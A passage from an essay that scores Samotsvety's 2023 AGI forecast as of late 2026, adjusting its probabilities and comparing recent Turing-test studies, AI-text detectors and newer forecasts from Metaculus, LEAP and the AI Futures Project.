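Epoch AI asked eight of its staff how much they trusted each judgment-based forecast in its review, which didn't include the XPT. Samotsvety got the largest average weight, 0.40, ahead of Metaculus (0.23), Cotra (0.17), Karnofsky (0.12) and the AI Impacts survey (0.08). Five of the eight ranked it first, and nobody gave it less than 0.24. Epoch AI explained that most of the staff knew Samotsvety and Metaculus and had relatively high trust in their forecasting ability. The review was first published with Samotsvety's older numbers, so the staff may have chosen these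 weights before they saw the January forecast.

In the 2022 post, Lifland had ranked his sources of forecasts about existential risk from AI, not about timelines. He ranked first individuals with great judgment who had studied the subject at length, such as Cotra and Carlsmith, followed by Samotsvety and then superforecasters. AI experts with good judgment who had spent less time on such forecasts came fourth, though he thought they might belong as high as second.

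He gave little weight to Metaculus because it rewards people for making shallow forecasts on many questions, and he guessed that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done the equivalent of reading Carlsmith's report. He also distrusted surveys of AI researchers, whose answers varied wildly with the wording of the question.

In the comments, one reader asked Lifland whether any consensus among experts could change his mind. He put the probability of something close to AGI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe, at 80%. He said he would drop to 70% only if surveyed experts gave about 25%, if their answers were fairly coherent, or about 10% if they weren't. Yagudin was more open to persuasion. He had moved somewhat towards later dates because only 17% of language-technology researchers in a recent survey agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve any important problem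 in their field.

The argument about superforecasters relied on two examples. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, superforecasters gave an 84% chance of no invasion and Lifland gave 55%. Both thought an invasion less likely than not, but his squared error was 0.30 and theirs was 0.71. During the Delta wave of Covid, superforecasters gave a 14% chance that average daily cases would exceed 140,000 and a 2% chance that they would exceed 210,000. The peak was about 150,000. This is weak evidence, as Lifland acknowledged, because things with a 14% chance do happen and cases never reached 210,000.

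When a commenter objected that such misses are easy to find after the fact, Lifland replied that he had had few to choose from. He had looked at the superforecasters' public page on perhaps 25 to 50 days, and it showed only about five forecasts at a time. He agreed that questions chosen in advance would make a better test, and said he would be excited to see a tournament between the two groups. The commenter, who had found the Covid question easy at the time, eventually accepted that the superforecasters might have made a real error rather than just failed to try.

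The January numbers cast doubt on Lifland's low opinion of Metaculus. In September, his group's probability for 2042 was well below the Metaculus crowd's. After more thought and more time with the latest systems, the group made almost exactly the same forecast as the crowd had in October.

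## How does the forecast look in December 2026?

### The score so far

On average, Samotsvety's forecasters gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2026. Suppose for now that it hasn't arrived and won't in the last weeks of December. The group thought this outcome 90% likely, so its squared error is 0.01. A forecaster who had given AGI a 1% chance would have done slightly better, but this is very weak evidence that they are the better forecaster, because the absence of AGI is only 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1 times as likely on their forecast as on Samotsvety's.

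The 31% for 2030 does need adjusting, because part of it was for years that have now passed. To adjust it, subtract the 10% chance that AGI would arrive by the end of 2026, then divide by the 90% chance that it wouldn't:

(0.31 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.23, or 23%

In the same way, 63% by 2050 becomes 59%, and 81% by 2100 becomes 79%. The year by which AGI has an even chance of arriving moves from 2041 to about 2044. (The forecasters didn't all give 10% for 2026. Interpolating between each person's own answers gives an average of about 11% by the end of this year, and about 22% instead of 23% for 2030.)

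Yagudin and colleagues didn't specify whether "by 2030" meant by the start or the end of 2030. The 23% figure is based on the end of each year, which leaves four years for AGI to arrive. If they meant the start of each year, a straight line between their averages puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2026 at 15%, and the adjusted figure for 2030 is 19%, with three years left. Both readings imply a chance of between 6% and 7% per year.

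This calculation accounts only for the fact that AGI hasn't arrived since January 2023. It leaves out the almost four years of rapid AI progress that the forecasters have seen since then. They have also seen no blockade or invasion of Taiwan. If that continues, the calculation should start from the 37% that the group's Taiwan footnote probably implied, which falls to roughly 30%.

The 2023 numbers need the same adjustment when quoted today. The 28% by 2030 in the 80,000 Hours review comes from Atkinson's fitted curves, which reach 10% in 2024. A straight line from there to 28% in 2030 passes through 16% at the end of 2026. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the chance that it arrives in the next four years is about 14%. In 2023 it hardly mattered whether people cited 28% or 31%, but after the adjustment the two forecasts are nine points apart.

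### Has an AI passed the test?

AI has passed a Turing test, but a much easier one than Samotsvety described. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had judges exchange text messages with a human and an AI at the same time, then decide which was the human. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a site that recruits people for studies. Each played four games as the judge and four as the human compared with the AI. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, each up to five minutes long.

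OpenAI's GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games, meaning the judge mistook it for the human and the human for the AI. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B won 56%. Both models were instructed to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows a lot about internet culture. Without this persona they won only 36% and 38%, even though they were still instructed to convince the judge that they were human. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%, so the judges could usually spot a poor imitation, but less reliably than one might hope.

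Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen also ran 396 games of exactly fifteen minutes with 205 other Prolific workers. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place and won 59% of its games. LLaMa again won 56%, and ELIZA won 17%.

| | Samotsvety's definition | Jones and Bergen's experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Make a good-faith attempt to unmask the AI | Undergraduates and online workers, who often made small talk |
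| Expert help | A top-5% human can consult experts on various topics | None |
| Length | Not stated (at least two hours on Metaculus) | Five or fifteen minutes |
| Pass mark | At least half of judges rate the AI more human than at least a third of the confederates | Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the human in 73% of games, and GPT-5 in 59% |

The models met Samotsvety's pass mark, which requires judges to rate the AI above at least a third of the humans. Judges compared the AI with only one human at a time, so it had to rank above that person, and it did in more than half of the judgments. The mark would be easier to reach with several human confederates, because the AI could then rank below most of them and still pass.

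The other conditions were far less demanding than Samotsvety's. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they said something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a standard trick for getting a model to disregard its instructions, but few did this. Jones and Bergen couldn't tell whether these strategies worked or whether better judges chose them. A judge who knew how language models fail would presumably try many such things, and would have much longer to do so under Metaculus's rules. Jones and Bergen left tests of an hour or more, and tests with expert judges, to future work.

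A much larger study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026. It collected 72,191 judgments from 1,916 people and 10 AI judges. Most of the study is even less like Samotsvety's test, because most of the human judges rated a single answer or a finished conversation and couldn't ask questions. When they read an AI's side of a conversation, they correctly labelled it as AI only 47% of the time.

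The study's small live test is more relevant. Judges who questioned a human and GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, identified them correctly every time. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, the preprint by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, suggests several reasons. When asked about politics or violence, the model might reveal itself by replying that it was an AI and couldn't answer. It could also easily discuss technical chemistry and physics that most people don't know. In a follow-up with 28 people, Zhang and colleagues switched off the safeguards on a different model, LLaMA-3-70B, and the judges no longer got every answer right.

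### Would more time or expertise help the judges?

It isn't clear how these results would change in a two-hour test. Among Prolific workers, LLaMa won 65% of the five-minute games and 56% of the fifteen-minute ones, but with only about 140 to 150 games of each kind, the drop could easily be due to chance. In Zhang and colleagues' live test with LLaMA-3-70B, judges did better as the conversation went on, though it lasted at most eight exchanges. Two hours is eight times as long as Jones and Bergen's longest games, which is a long way to extrapolate from such small effects.

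The evidence on expertise is also mixed. The 33 AI experts in Zhang and colleagues' language tests were better than other judges at recognising AI answers, but not significantly better at recognising human ones. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, people who reported knowing more about language models were no more accurate. But knowing more about AI than other undergraduates doesn't make someone an AI expert, so Zhang's result is probably the better guide to Samotsvety's test. It may even understate the experts' advantage, because they couldn't question anyone.

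Software may help more than either. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested programs on 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute games, where they had to pick the conversation with the human. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, was right 89% of the time when it saw the replies without the judge's questions. The more recent language models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were right 78% and 76% of the time, compared with 55% for the original human judges. When the AI had the slangy persona, Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 59% and the human judges to 40%, but GPTZero did about as well.

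Samotsvety's definition mentions experts but not their tools. If one of the experts could run GPTZero on the conversation, these AIs would win only about one game in nine, and none would pass. This fits Sempere's argument that there may always be some way to identify an AI, but doesn't prove it, because the transcripts come from models that are now old. GPTZero was also right only 59% of the time against ELIZA, which doesn't write like a modern language model, though the two language models caught ELIZA every time. A new AI with an unfamiliar style might escape GPTZero too.

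None of these studies used the test in Samotsvety's definition, so their results don't show that an AI would pass it. They do show that the pass mark is no longer much of an obstacle, but it's still uncertain how AI would do against capable, well-prepared judges with plenty of time.

### Has AGI arrived "in spirit"?

The forecasters had instructions to read the definition "in spirit", so the lack of a proper test doesn't settle whether AGI has arrived. By late 2026, the best AI systems can do mathematics and programming that very few people can. Such a system might still fail a Turing test, but it would be odd to conclude from that that its abilities were below human level.

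Jones and Bergen's analysis supports this view to some extent. Judges who explained their choice by saying that one participant lacked some piece of knowledge were among the most accurate, because not knowing things is now a sign of being human. An AI must therefore hide part of what it knows to pass. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test may measure how humanlike a system seems, not how intelligent it is, and that the difference has grown as machines have become better at intellectual tasks. (Samotsvety's version might be fairer to AI in this respect. If a human confederate can consult a chemist, knowing a lot of chemistry doesn't give the AI away.)

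The case against is that AGI has to be general, and excellent mathematics or a convincing chat shows only some abilities. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a panel of experts and superforecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a definition that requires more breadth. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"; Lee, 2026) reports that under this definition, AI must outperform the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The Turing test experiments don't come close to showing that AI can do this.

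Even people who expect AGI very soon still speak of it as something in the future. Lee's article is about the *State of AI Report 2026*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published on 8 October. The last of its nine predictions for the following twelve months is "AGI 2027", so Benaich presumably didn't think that AGI already existed. Lee complains that the prediction doesn't come with a definition, so it is unclear how anyone will score it a year from now. Benaich scores his own predictions each year, and counted two of the previous ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

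Some researchers would rather drop the comparison with humans. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, an AI research centre at the University of Cambridge, describes an article in *Science* that criticises judging AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a person. According to the article, this focus on humanlike intelligence still shapes discussions of AGI, although researchers largely gave up the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago. Dropping the comparison may be a good way to think about AI progress in general, but it doesn't help to score a forecast that depends on that comparison.

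The case that AGI hasn't arrived seems stronger, mainly because the definition requires breadth, but reasonable people could disagree. If a judge decided that AGI had arrived by the end of 2026, the squared error on the group's 10% would be 0.81 instead of 0.01. Samotsvety would still look better than most other forecasters of the time, who expected AGI later. On the 2030 question, for example, its squared error would be 0.48, compared with 0.77 for the 12% that Epoch AI derived from the 2022 survey of AI researchers.

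### More recent forecasts

The closest match to Samotsvety's forecast is the Metaculus question the group based its definition on. In October 2025, the median forecast for when an AI would first pass that question's long, informed, adversarial Turing test was May 2029. This is twelve years before Samotsvety's 50% year, even though the Metaculus test has stricter conditions. The 175 Metaculus forecasters evidently thought a pass before 2030 was more likely than not, whereas the adjusted Samotsvety figure is 23%.

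The inventor Ray Kurzweil has a well-known bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that an AI will pass a Turing test. Metaculus forecasters gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass the bet's test before 2030. Their median of May 2029 for the other test implies a noticeably lower chance by the same date. That test requires judges with expert knowledge of AI, which may explain much of the difference, though different people may have answered the two questions.

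Metaculus has two more questions about general AI, each of which requires a single system to pass four tests. The easier version combines a Turing test with a language puzzle, a maths exam and a video game. The harder one combines a two-hour adversarial Turing test with robotic assembly, expert-level questions and programming. In July 2026, the medians were September 2027 for the easier version and November 2030 for the harder one. The second date is striking because robotic assembly requires a good deal of skill in the physical world.

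Lifland, who wrote up Samotsvety's 2022 forecast, is now part of the AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*. The group regularly publishes forecasts of when there will be an "automated coder", which Lee describes as AI that can do an AI company's coding in place of people. In April 2026 Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo expected one in 2028. An automated coder needn't be AGI, because it could be excellent at software and poor at other work, so Kokotajlo's date can't be compared directly with Samotsvety's.

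The LEAP panel expected AGI much later. It answered in April and May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the results in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Assuming AGI comes this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, January 2023, adjusted for no AGI by the end of 2026 | AI able to pass an adversarial Turing test, read "in spirit" | About 2044 |
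| Metaculus, October 2025 | Two-hour adversarial Turing test with judges who know AI well | May 2029 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Easier set of four tests | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Harder set of four tests, including robotics | November 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | AI that replaces human coders at an AI company | 2028 |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals at most non-physical work | 2050, if this century |
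| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Same | 2047, if this century |

Samotsvety's 2044 isn't directly comparable with the LEAP dates, though they look close, because LEAP's medians leave out the possibility that AGI never comes or comes after 2100. Samotsvety gave that possibility 19%. If we assume that AGI arrives between 2027 and 2100, a period to which Samotsvety gave 71%, the group's median becomes about 2038. That is when its original cumulative probability reaches 45.5%, which is the 10% it gave to the years before 2027 plus half of the 71%. The LEAP superforecasters' median is about nine years later than this adjusted date, and the experts' is about twelve years later.

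The definitions could easily account for that. Passing for a human in conversation is a much lower standard than outperforming the best professionals at nearly all office work for a reasonable price. Someone could expect AI to pass the Metaculus test in 2029 and meet the LEAP standard in 2050 without contradiction.

It is harder to tell how far superforecasters have moved since 2022, when those in the XPT gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070 on the FTX Foundation's economic definition, because the LEAP median of 2047 doesn't show how likely they think AGI is this century. If they think it is at least 50% likely, they give it at least a 25% chance by 2047. That would be nearly twice the 2022 probability, for a date 23 years earlier.
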